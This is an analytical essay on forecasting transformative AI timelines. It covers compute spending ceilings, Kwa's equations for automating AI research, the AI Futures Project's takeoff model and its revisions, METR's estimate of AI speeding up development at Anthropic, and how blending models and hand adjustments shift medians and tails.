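Developers cannot sustain recent rates of spending growth for long. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimated that the cost of training runs grew about threefold a year between 2009 and July 2022 (0.49 orders of magnitude, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.56). Following Cotra, it used $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP in 2021, as its spending threshold.

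GPT-4 cost roughly $50 million to train in 2022. If costs kept growing threefold a year, they would reach 1% of GDP in about 2030, and the two ends of the interval give 2029 and 2033. Spending would then hit Cotra's ceiling about 17 years earlier than in her model, and before most current median forecasts for TAI. The ceiling used to affect only the long tail, but it would now affect the median too.

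By the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026), AI companies had revenues in the tens of billions of dollars a year and were building data centres that each cost a comparable amount. The cost of one such data centre is within about one order of magnitude of the ceiling, but it serves many training runs over several years, and a single run costs much less. Revenue of this size weakens the case for a fixed ceiling. Some participants in the tournament argued that AI's effect on the economy could raise the spending limit arbitrarily high. A company that earns back its training budget can also justify the spending without a national megaproject.

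Several forecasters expect compute growth to slow between about 2028 and 2030. The OpenAI projection that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used has growth slowing after 2028, and Kwa's model has it slowing in 2030. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the start of the slowdown about four years away, around 2029. Epoch AI projected the number of large models up to 2030 under a conservative and an aggressive scenario for investment in the largest training run, based on past variation, current spending and possible bottlenecks.

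These views are not independent measurements, and earlier forecasts of a limit have a poor record. In 2018 Ryan Carey estimated that spending on the largest runs would hit 1% of US GDP within 3.5 to 10 years. *AI and Compute* projected that the supply of AI chips would reach a breaking point in December 2025, or by December 2026 even if there were ten times as many available chips as it counted. No such break is visible so far. In 2026 Redwood Research expected faster progress in effective compute than in 2025.

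Part of the explanation is that forecasters extrapolated too steep a trend. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.6 months, but later data showed a doubling time of about six months. Slower growth reaches a fixed limit later. Rising demand also pays for new chip factories, so projections based on existing supply are likely to be too low.

Cotra's model leaves out limits on the supply of chips and electricity. It multiplies dollars by FLOP per dollar, which assumes that the hardware is for sale at that price. If factories and power plants can't keep up, the largest training run is limited to what suppliers can deliver, even if a developer could afford more. Unlike a ceiling on spending, such a shortage can end. Superforecasters also mentioned war over Taiwan, scarce materials and physical limits as reasons why prices might fall slowly.

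The length of training runs is a more certain limit. Longer runs account for some of the 3.6-fold yearly growth in compute, but participants in the tournament broadly agreed that runs of more than a few months are unwise. Once runs reach that length, this source of growth stops.

### How much growth remains after a slowdown

If spending grows only as fast as GDP after 2030 and hardware improves at Cotra's rate, compute for the largest run grows by about 0.13 OOMs a year instead of 0.56. The effect on algorithmic progress is less clear. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute grows by about 0.6 OOMs a year. If algorithmic progress depends on experiments that need compute, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assumed, and slows in the same proportion, growth in effective compute falls to about 0.25 OOMs a year.

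| Growth in effective compute from 10^29 FLOP in late 2026 | Chance by the end of 2029 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 OOMs a year throughout (Cotra's rate) | 6% | 2043 |
| 1 OOM a year throughout | 19% | 2033 |
| 1 OOM a year until the end of 2029, then 0.6 | 19% | 2035 |
| 1 OOM a year until the end of 2029, then 0.25 | 19% | 2044 |

The last row has about the same median as the first but three times the chance of early arrival. Two forecasters could agree on a median of 2044 while one of them thought the next three years were far more dangerous. The rows with a slowdown differ from each other by nine years only because they make different assumptions about how strongly algorithmic progress depends on compute. AI that does research could weaken that dependence.

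Slower growth also spreads late arrival dates over more years, which the AI Futures Project attributed to human labour as well as compute. Researchers find the algorithmic improvements, so when companies can no longer expand their research staff quickly, algorithmic progress slows at about the same time as growth in compute, and both slowdowns spread out the dates.

### Faster growth against an early ceiling

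One view is that growth will exceed the recent trend, because AI revenue will fund further investment and people will keep buying AI. Another is that growth will soon hit a limit on money, chips or power. The invented example can represent both views. The first row below is the baseline, and the others change the early growth rate or the limit.

| Assumption | Chance by January 2030 | Median | Chance after January 2060, or never |
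|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 1 OOM a year until January 2032 | 10.6% | 2044 | 15.9% |
| 1.3 OOMs a year until January 2032 | 15.3% | 2038 | 8.5% |
| 1.3 OOMs a year until supply reaches 5 OOMs | 15.3% | 2042 | 14.2% |
| 1 OOM a year until January 2029 | 7.5% | 2053 | 33.1% |
| 1.3 OOMs a year until January 2029 | 9.9% | 2050 | 27.8% |
| Two-year halt from January 2029, then as in the baseline | 6.7% | 2046 | 19.1% |

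The second and third rows have the same fast growth. In the second row, the slowdown comes on a fixed date, so faster growth adds 1.5 OOMs before then. In the third row, the slowdown comes at a fixed level, such as a share of GDP, and faster growth only reaches that level 14 months sooner. The median therefore moves about one year earlier instead of six. People who predict faster growth but also accept a ceiling on spending should expect a higher chance of early arrival but only a slightly earlier median.

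A slowdown in 2029 delays the median by nine years and doubles the chance of arrival after 2060. It reduces the chance of arrival by 2030 much less, because it starts only a year before then. Faster growth before the slowdown reverses most of that reduction but only three of the nine years of delay in the median.

The two-year halt represents a shortage of chips or power that suppliers eventually overcome. It lowers the chance by 2030 more than a permanent slowdown from the same date does, because supply stops completely in the year before 2030. But it delays every later date by only two years, so it has little effect on the median and the long tail. Someone who expects a power shortage in 2029 and someone who expects investors to lose interest that year may describe their views in similar words, but their medians differ by seven years.

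A forecaster who can't choose between the fast view (1.3 OOMs a year until 2032) and the early-ceiling view (1 OOM a year until 2029) can average them with equal weight. The chance of arrival by 2030 is then 11.4% and the median is mid-2045, both close to the baseline. The chance of arrival after 2060 rises to 20.8%, because the increase under the early-ceiling view is much larger than the decrease under the fast view.

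## Automation of AI research and the fastest scenarios

In the supply curves so far, algorithms improve at a set rate. But AI systems now do part of the research that improves them. If AI takes over more of that research, algorithms improve faster, which raises effective compute and produces more capable systems that can take over still more of the work. The forecaster then has to solve for the supply curve, because each year's supply depends on how capable AI became in earlier years.

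Two forces work against this feedback loop. Improvements get harder to find as software gets better, and research needs experiments, which use computing power that AI researchers cannot simply create. The balance between these forces is easiest to see in Kwa's model for METR, because it has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

### Kwa's two equations

The first equation in METR's note gives the growth of software efficiency S, the factor by which better algorithms multiply compute:

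S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β).

L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. Kwa assumes that people work only on the tasks AI can't do, so the same staff get through those tasks 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating half the tasks doubles effective labour, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The exponents α and ζ set how much research output rises with labour and with compute. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software, which is research output divided by S^β, so a higher β means progress gets harder more quickly.

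The second equation determines how much AI can automate:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The parameter v sets how quickly automation responds to more capable AI. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute, which is 4.5 times as much at one end of Kwa's range for 1/v and 67 times as much at the other.

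| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| f in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v, the slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| β, how fast improvements get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |
| α + ζ, returns to labour and compute together | 0.8 to 1 |
| α/(α + ζ), labour's share | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Human labour L | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
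| Compute C | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold in 2030, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

Kwa calls these values educated guesses. He draws each uncertain value independently from a triangular distribution, which peaks inside the range and falls to zero at both ends. In the median run, automation passes 99% in 2032 (late 2032 in his introduction, mid-2032 in his list of results).

The second equation amounts to a requirement distribution. To get from today's f to 99%, the log of effective compute has to rise by 1/v times the change in the log odds of f. With the middle values, the requirement is 6.3 OOMs. It falls to 3.0 OOMs if f starts at 50% and automation is as quick as Kwa allows, and rises to 10.4 if f starts at 25% and automation is as slow as he allows. At today's 1.1 OOMs a year, the middle requirement would take just under six years, so the requirement and today's growth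 rate determine most of the forecast before the feedback loop is included.

Three of Kwa's assumptions are deliberately conservative. Automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, extra work on automated tasks can't replace work on the remaining ones, and capabilities don't accelerate on their own. But he also assumes that enough labour can always compensate for a shortage of compute, and vice versa, which makes his dates earlier.

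### How many months the loop saves

The table below gives numerical solutions to the equations, which show how much of the result comes from AI speeding up research. The three sets of parameters put every uncertain parameter at the fast end, the middle, or the slow end of its range. Compute doubles during 2029. In the column without the loop, AI can still become able to do 99% of the tasks, but this doesn't speed up research.

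| Parameters | 99% automation | Same, without the loop | Software growth on arrival | Compute per unit of effective labour, against January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the fast end | September 2027 | March 2028 | over 200-fold a year | 1/32 |
| All in the middle | early 2033 | late 2033 | 2.6-fold a year | 1/2.6 |
| All at the slow end | late 2045 | spring 2046 | 1.4-fold a year | about 110 times |

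The loop shortens the wait by five to nine months in all three runs, which is about a quarter of the wait in the fast run but less than a tenth in the middle one. The two outer rows are extreme because they need every parameter to be at the same end of its range, but they show the limits of what Kwa's ranges allow.

Two exponents make the loop weak in the middle run. Labour's exponent is about 0.21, so making effective labour 60 times larger raises research output only about 2.4-fold. A one-off doubling of research output then raises the growth rate only temporarily, because each software improvement makes the next one harder. The doubling eventually makes S larger by a factor of 2^(1/β), or about 3 with β at 0.65. In January 2035, research output in the middle run is about 600 times its 2026 level, well inside Kwa's range of 300 to 3,000. Automation accounts for only about a factor of three,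 and compute and extra staff account for the rest.

The runs differ much more in how fast software is improving when AI reaches 99% automation. In the fast run, it is improving more than 200-fold a year by then, up from 5-fold in 2026. In the middle run, it is improving 2.6-fold a year, which is slower than today.

### When it matters whether labour can replace compute

Kwa combines labour and compute with a Cobb-Douglas function, as in the first equation, so 100 times as much labour always multiplies output by the same factor, however scarce compute is. The AI Futures Model uses a more general function that treats the two as slight complements, so extra labour without extra compute helps less and less. Kwa defended his simpler choice on the grounds that the ratio of compute to labour changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. He added that the ratio matters most in the fastest runs and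 stays around 1:1 in runs that reach 99% automation around 2034.

If labour and compute grow at the same rate, both functions give the same output. In the fast run, effective labour outgrows compute 32-fold. Under Cobb-Douglas, this raises research output 3.4-fold compared with equal growth. The gain is 2.8-fold with the AI Futures Project's median estimate of how well labour can replace compute, and there is no gain if neither can replace the other at all. In the middle run, labour outgrows compute only 2.6-fold, and the gain is about 1.2-fold under both Cobb-Douglas and the median estimate.

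Whether AI researchers can make progress without more experiments strongly affects the chance of automation by 2028 but has very little effect on a median in the early 2030s. It matters again in the slowest runs, where compute accumulates and human labour is scarce. A reader who put the more general function into Kwa's code found that it made little difference to the overall date, perhaps delaying it by two years. This surprised the reader because economists usually treat the question as crucial, but Kwa's argument implies that the effect on the overall date should be small.

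### What delays Kwa's median

Kwa's sensitivity chart shows the median year of 99% automation at each value of one parameter, with the other parameters sampled from their distributions. β and 1/v affect the median most, and the other parameters have only modest effects. Labour's share barely changes the median, since labour and compute both grow quickly and either can drive progress. Labour's share matters more in the fast runs, but the chart can't show this because it plots only medians.

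Even the two strongest parameters move the date only modestly. The median stays before 2036 unless 1/v is above 3.6, and a β of 0.9 delays it only to 2034. Kwa concluded that arrival after 2036 would require both slow automation and steep diminishing returns. He also thought any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

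Another forecaster called the model's forecast of 99% automation before 2040 implausibly confident, and Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than that. He spent about 15 hours on the model and doubts that anyone could check it against the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

The same reader who tested the production function also set β so high that algorithms stopped improving, and the model still reached 99% automation by 2045. Compute growth alone is enough because Kwa assumes compute will grow roughly 200,000-fold, or 5.4 OOMs, between 2026 and 2045, and he counts an OOM of compute the same as an OOM of better algorithms in his second equation. The reader concluded that much of the result depends on the shape of the automation curve and the assumed growth in compute. Kwa agreed about the curve and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

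Even in a model built to study research automation, the median depends more on how fast the industry can buy chips than on the feedback loop. In the middle run, if compute growth dropped to 1.25-fold a year in January 2030, instead of slowing to that rate by 2058, the date of 99% automation would move from early 2033 to mid-2036, a delay of more than three years. Switching off the feedback loop delays that date by nine months. The slowdown doesn't affect the fast run, which finishes in 2027.

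### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model has a stronger loop, partly because it separates two research skills. Coding turns ideas into experiments, while *research taste* is the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Better coding eventually stops helping much because compute limits how many experiments a company can run. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so a shortage of compute limits its benefits less.

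The model's first stage ends when the Automated Coder arrives. Its length depends mostly on compute, staff and the trend in coding ability, though AI's help with research shortens it somewhat. The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI whose research taste matches the best human researcher's and which can therefore take over AI research completely. Its length depends on how much automated coding helps, how good AI's research taste is when the Automated Coder arrives, and how quickly that taste improves. In the third stage, AI systems improve themselves up to superintelligence, which the project defines as an AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

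The project's new model added roughly five years to the wait for a superhuman coder. About two of those years came from correcting the old model, which overestimated how much AI would speed up research before that point. The old model did not properly account for diminishing returns, so a lasting 2x speed-up in research permanently doubled the growth of software efficiency. It also overestimated the effect of AI systems that were only partway to being superhuman coders, and a bug accounted for about half of that second error.

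### Whether each doubling gets faster

In the project's model, whether progress speeds up or peters out once AI does all the research depends on a ratio called b. This ratio is how long each doubling of the research speed-up takes relative to the previous one, assuming that only research taste improves while coding ability and compute stay fixed. If b is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If it is below 1, doublings come faster and faster until progress reaches some physical limit, a scenario the project calls a taste-only singularity.

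The formula for b follows from the same law of diminishing returns that Kwa uses. The growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to T/S^β, where T is research taste. If taste rises in proportion to S^m, one doubling of taste needs S to grow by a factor of 2^(1/m). That growth changes the growth rate by a factor of 2^(1 − β/m), so the next doubling takes

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long. Doublings speed up only if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, meaning that m is larger than β. With Lifland's median parameters, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so b is about 1.2. If the first doubling took three months, six doublings would take about 30 months at that value and about 9 months at b = 0.7.

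The project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, implied a b of roughly 0.7. In the December 2025 model, 38% of runs have a b below 1 and 17% are at least as aggressive as *AI 2027*. These figures hold compute and coding fixed, but both keep growing in the full model, so a run with b slightly above 1 can still reach superintelligence fairly quickly. Lifland put a 30% chance on going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, and 60% within three years. He raised these from the model's 26% and 43%, partly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds hardware.

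### Why the early runs are also the fast ones

The project then kept only the runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Of these, 35% have a more aggressive (lower) b than *AI 2027*, twice the share among all runs. A run with such a low b is about 2.6 times as likely as other runs to produce a superhuman coder in 2027. The model's overall distribution of takeoff speeds therefore understates the chance of a very fast takeoff if a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, although about two thirds of the early runs are still less aggressive than *AI 2027*.

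The project gives two causes for this pattern. Some parameters make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder, so they bring that milestone forward and speed up what follows it. The forecasters also built in a correlation between how quickly coding ability and research taste improve. They do not say how much of the rise from 17% to 35% comes from each cause. The first cause follows from the model's mechanism, but the correlation is an assumption. It is a reasonable one, since a training method that makes AI better at coding probably also improves its judgement about experiments. Without the correlation, the rise should be smaller, and rerunning the model with it set to zero would show by how much.

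Kokotajlo isn't sure that short timelines and fast takeoff go together, and part of him expects the opposite. If AI takes longer to arrive, far more compute will have accumulated by then, and the first methods to reach the threshold will probably use it wastefully. Improving those methods could then produce enormous gains very quickly. The calculation of b can't account for this because it holds compute fixed. Kwa's equations can't either. Their slow run has 110 times as much compute for each unit of effective labour but the slowest software progress, because the parameter values that delay AI in that run also make improvements hard to find.

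If Kokotajlo's suspicion is right, a late transition could still be fast, and early arrival is less closely linked to speed than it appears in the filtered runs. Neither view has much evidence yet, since nobody has observed fully automated research. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines.

### Changes to the loop in August 2026

In its August update, the AI Futures Project made two changes with opposite effects on takeoff speed. It began to simulate the leading model's training run explicitly, because an algorithmic improvement does little until a company has trained a model that uses it. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast one less likely. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves with effective compute from 2.1 to 2.3, because of early results from P-Zero Research. He raised his estimate of how much more a top researcher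 gets from each experiment than a median one from 3.7 times to 4 times.

Both of Lifland's changes raise m. If m is proportional to the first number and to the logarithm of the second, it rises from 0.248 to about 0.29, and b falls from 1.2 to about 1.07. Kokotajlo uses 3 for the first number and about 4 for the second, which would give a b of about 0.9 with Lifland's β. These conversions are rough, but they show that small differences in the inputs can determine whether a takeoff accelerates by itself or needs more compute. Lifland and Kokotajlo are colleagues who share a model and most of its evidence, yet their inputs lead to different outcomes.

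### The speed-up METR measured at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 investigation at Anthropic gives the first outside estimate of how much AI is already speeding up its own development. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 times in an earlier Anthropic system card because it includes unreleased models. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. That leaves AI's own contribution, which Lifland and colleagues estimate at about 1.7 times, as the main cause.

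In Kwa's equations, automation speeds up research by a factor of (1/(1 − f))^α. By November 2026 this factor is about 1.2 in the middle run and 2.0 in the fast run, which sets every parameter at its fast end. METR's figure of 1.7 is closer to the fast run. The true gap between it and the middle run is probably wider, because METR's figure covers all progress, including the part from extra compute, which AI does not speed up. To get 1.7 with the middle value of α, AI would have to multiply research labour by about 12.

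In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure from a few months before. This almost exactly matches Kwa's equation, but the match gives the equation very little support. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity gain doesn't produce an equal gain for the company.

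The benchmark estimate may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR also saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months. This is the evidence most relevant to whether labour can replace compute, but METR said it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and had no confidence in the conclusion.

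The result also surprised the AI Futures Project. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that match the new estimate, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher among them is February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the median moved later, because runs that meet both conditions accelerate less steeply than runs that meet only the November one.

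The sharp shift in the estimate is more reliable than the date itself, February 2027. Fewer than one run in 25 passes the filter, and those runs come from the edge of the forecasters' priors, where several parameters are extreme at the same time. The filter also brings in the correlations the forecasters built into the model, so selecting for fast progress now automatically selects for fast progress later. A result this unlikely under the model may also mean that the model's structure is wrong, and filtering its runs wouldn't fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion.

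Simpler methods that avoid the filter give slightly later dates. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's data on automated tasks gives late 2027, and extending staff estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. These methods mostly leave out further acceleration from automation. They also rely heavily on evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

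Before the METR report, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The project's forecasters now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. If they are right, the fast runs are no longer in the tail of the distribution. Kwa could treat the trade-off between labour and compute as minor because his median fell in 2032, when the two are still roughly in balance. With a median in 2027, that trade-off becomes one of the most important inputs.

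## Model choice and limits that no model includes

Averaging over uncertain inputs accounts only for the uncertainty that a model includes. A forecaster may also doubt the model itself, and that doubt can matter more than any single input. When the AI Futures Project replaced its timelines model in December 2025, the switch changed its forecast more than new evidence about AI did. The new model gives only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives by the old model's median date. Someone who trusted both models equally would put that chance at about 30%, the average of 9% and 50%.

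### Blending a fast model with a slow one

Forecasters who can't choose between two models often give each a weight and average the curves. If the fast model has weight w, then

P(T ≤ t) = w × F_fast(t) + (1 − w) × F_slow(t).

The effect of the weight given to each model depends on how much their forecasts overlap. In an invented example, the fast model spreads the probability of arrival evenly from January 2027 to January 2031, and the slow one from January 2036 to January 2056.

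| Weight on the fast model | 10th percentile date | Median | 90th percentile date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2037 | 2045 | 2053 |
| 15% | 2029 | 2044 | 2053 |
| 45% | 2027 | 2037 | 2052 |
| 55% | 2027 | 2030 | 2051 |
| 85% | 2027 | 2029 | 2042 |
| 95% | 2027 | 2029 | 2030 |

Each percentile date jumps from the slow model's range to the fast model's when the weight on the fast model passes that percentile. Raising that weight from 45% to 55% moves the median by seven years and the tails by less than one. Raising it from 5% to 15% causes the same kind of jump in the 10th percentile date and barely moves the median. A forecaster torn between two such models has most reason to distrust the median, since nobody can justify choosing 55% over 45%.

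When two models have the same median, the weight given to each changes the tails of the blended forecast but not its median. Suppose one model spreads the probability of arrival evenly from 2031 to 2037, while the other spreads half evenly from 2027 to 2034 and half evenly from 2034 to 2074. Any blend of the two has a median of January 2034. But raising the weight on the narrow model from 25% to 75% lowers the chance of arrival by January 2030 from 16% to 5% and moves the 90th percentile from 2063 to 2042.

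The project's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder (AC) is a blend of this second kind. Its three anchors gave similar dates, so their weights matter little for the median. But the weights can matter for the long tail, because the time-horizon anchor is very sensitive to whether doublings get harder.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The best-documented argument about a blend concerns the timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its simpler version, METR's time horizon at 80% reliability started at 15 minutes and doubled every 4.5 months in the median case. A superhuman coder arrived when the horizon reached a threshold that Eli Lifland put at about ten years of work, which takes about 16 doublings.

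In about 40 to 45% of the runs, the horizon grew exponentially. In a similar share it grew superexponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and the horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. The model then shortened the timeline in every run to allow for AI speeding up research.

A commenter who had run the code objected that this branch controlled everything from the 5th percentile to the median, so the current time horizon hardly affected the forecast. In one test, the starting horizon was set to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times too short, and the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026. A computational physicist who reviewed the model separately made the same complaint about the curve, and added that the forecasters had given the 10% no uncertainty.

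A simplified reconstruction of the model tests how much of this is right. It makes 45% of the runs superexponential and the rest exponential. It draws the first doubling time from the model's range (an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months), fixes the threshold at ten years, and leaves out the speed-up from AI research.

| Assumptions | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon starts at 15 minutes | 2.1 years | 4.8 years | 10.3 years |
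| Horizon starts at 1 hour | 2.0 years | 4.3 years | 9.1 years |
| Horizon starts at 15 nanoseconds | 2.7 years | 11.1 years | 32.4 years |
| Starts at 15 minutes, 20% of runs superexponential | 2.7 years | 5.7 years | 11.5 years |

The superexponential branch produces over 90% of the runs in the near-term tail, those that arrive before the 10th percentile date. The absurd starting point delays that date by only about six months. The other runs supply about 95% of the long tail, the arrivals after the 90th percentile date.

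A branch with 45% of the runs cannot set the median alone, and here about 70% of the runs that arrive before the median are superexponential. For realistic starting points the median moves little, as the commenter said. With the 15-nanosecond start it moves by more than six years, and in the project's actual simulation it moved to 2035. Lifland noted in his first reply that the medians on the commenter's own graph ran from 2027 to 2035. The commenter also said at one point that the runs that are not superexponential set both outer percentiles, but they set only the 90th.

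Lifland defended the similar early percentiles because faster-than-exponential growth might bring an early arrival. He also thought a peak around 2027 or 2028 was reasonable, because he expected growth in investment and research staff to slow around 2029. After more discussion he agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low. He would have given faster-than-exponential growth much less weight if AI systems were that weak, so the 45% weight on that branch made sense only near his original starting horizon. He had written that part of the model quickly and said it was crude. A later version used a range for the 10% figure.

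The two sides also disagreed about whether the branch deserved its weight. The project argued that people need fewer new skills to go from one-week tasks to one-year tasks than from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. The physicist doubted that this holds for language models, which learn from examples, because there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects. The project made a stronger argument later, in its December 2025 model, that AI systems should eventually beat people at tasks of every length. This implies that the trend has to bend upwards at some point, but not when.

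METR's data could not settle the matter. The physicist fitted two three-parameter curves to it, both growing faster than exponentially, and they matched the measurements about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months. The commenter also suspected double counting, because the project cited the recent acceleration in METR's trend as evidence for the superexponential branch, while its separate allowance for AI-assisted research could have explained the same acceleration. Lifland saw these as two distinct effects, which they are in principle, but a dozen data points are too few to separate them.

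Lifland also said that a more rigorous version would have taken much longer and would probably have reached a similar conclusion about how plausible AGI by 2027 was. The project's next model did not support this at first, since its median was years later. Evidence from late 2026 has made 2027 plausible again. Both changes came from things the April model did not represent well, which is a reason to give some weight to the possibility that a forecast is wrong in ways its own percentiles don't cover.

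### Adjusting the output by hand

Forecasters who know this usually adjust the model's results. In December 2025, Lifland set his dates for the AC later than the model's, with a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085, partly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. He had made a similar correction to the AI 2027 model, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder when his own estimate was 2030. By December 2025 he thought 2030 was closer to right. He made a smaller correction to the new model because it had been tested more.

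His other reason was that the model assumes progress on training data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Data could be a worse bottleneck than that, especially where developers can't rely on synthetic data. He guessed that modelling this would lengthen timelines a little.

Daniel Kokotajlo widened the distribution on both sides of the model's median because he saw reasons for both shorter and longer timelines. His intuition was that the AC was less than five years away, given how much agentic coding had improved in the previous year. But he thought two weaknesses of current AI might be serious: systems don't keep learning after training as people do, and they need far more data. He couldn't tell how much of the gap with humans researchers had already closed on either. He also reran the model with a purely exponential horizon trend and his other parameters unchanged. This moved his median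 for the AC five years later, to 2034, a larger shift than Lifland's whole allowance for error. With the faster doubling time of recent years, the exponential version gave 2030.

Brendan Halstead, the third author, published his first forecast in August 2026. With his parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of the AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. That felt too confident to him, so he cut the figures to 60% and 80%. The cut raises the chance of arrival after January 2030 by a third, from 30% to 40%, but roughly doubles the chance of arrival after January 2035.

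Some of his reasons supported earlier dates. AI's judgement about research seemed to be improving faster than he had assumed, and he now thought the model's projections of AI spending, made the previous December, were too low. Other reasons supported later dates. Companies may be limited by whether they can trust an AI's reasoning and intentions, which might improve more slowly than its technical skill. He also moved the median later to allow for unknown problems.

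These are the forecasts for the AC that the three published that month:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile date | Median | 90th percentile date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasts use the same model. Their 10th percentile dates are five months apart, their medians about two years apart, and their 90th percentile dates forty years apart. Kokotajlo's distribution is narrow because he kept the model's output almost unchanged. He moved his date one month earlier because of a different kind of check.

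That check compares events with the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. Kokotajlo took 75% to imply an AC in mid-2027 and 60% to imply one in early 2028.

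The method is attractive because it needs no equations, but the pace it gives depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging them individually gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The method also assumes the scenario's order of events. The project had always described the scenario as faster than its forecasters' medians and close to their modes, or most likely dates. A reader pointed out that a story written by asking what is most likely to happen next will run early. Delays are skewed, so if ten stages each last an exponentially distributed time with a mean of four months, the most likely length of each stage is zero, but the most likely total is 36 months.

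Lifland's own forecasts show which parts of a distribution move with new evidence. Between December and August, his 10th percentile date stayed at mid-2027, while his median moved two and a half years earlier and his 90th percentile date about fifteen years earlier. His November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 implies a median for the AC in 2027 or earlier, a change of at least two years in under three months.

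His December correction for model error now seems to have moved the forecast in the wrong direction, since the unadjusted date of late 2030 was closer to his later view. One earlier success was weak evidence that unknown errors delay AI. Nothing since then has tested his correction to the long tail.

### When a model's form makes it confident

Hand adjustments assume that the forecaster notices when a model is too narrow. Another forecaster, Lifland, thought Thomas Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040. Kwa was more uncertain than his model implied, but he had no considered probabilities for his own view and said he would probably need more simple models designed for slow cases.

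The forecast's confidence comes partly from the priors. No input can lie outside its range, and even the run with every uncertain input at its slow end reaches 99% automation in late 2045. The model therefore gives essentially no probability to arrival after the mid-2040s, and no sampled run can show progress stalling. Kwa described a stall in which growth in compute and research staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a new architecture, and the companies run out of useful new things to spend resources on. His inputs include the slowdown in growth, but the equations would not hold under the other two conditions.

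The two also disagreed about whether evidence could narrow the range. Kwa based his argument on AI's uplift, meaning how much it multiplies research labour. In his model, an uplift of 1.6x at the start of 2026 would mean AI was doing 37.5% of the work. If it had been doing at most 20% a year earlier, the log odds of automation had risen by about 0.88 since then. At that rate, automation would pass 95% after about four more years. Allowing for slower growth in compute later on, Kwa thought this ruled out most dates after about 2045.

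Lifland replied that there was very little evidence about current uplift or its trend, including whether automation follows an S-shaped curve at all. The arithmetic supports his caution, because if AI had been doing 30% of the work at the start of 2025 instead of 20%, the same calculation would give about ten years instead of four. Kwa accepted that forecasters needed better data, but he remained unsure whether later tasks will be as easy to automate as the early ones, which no measurement of early tasks can show.

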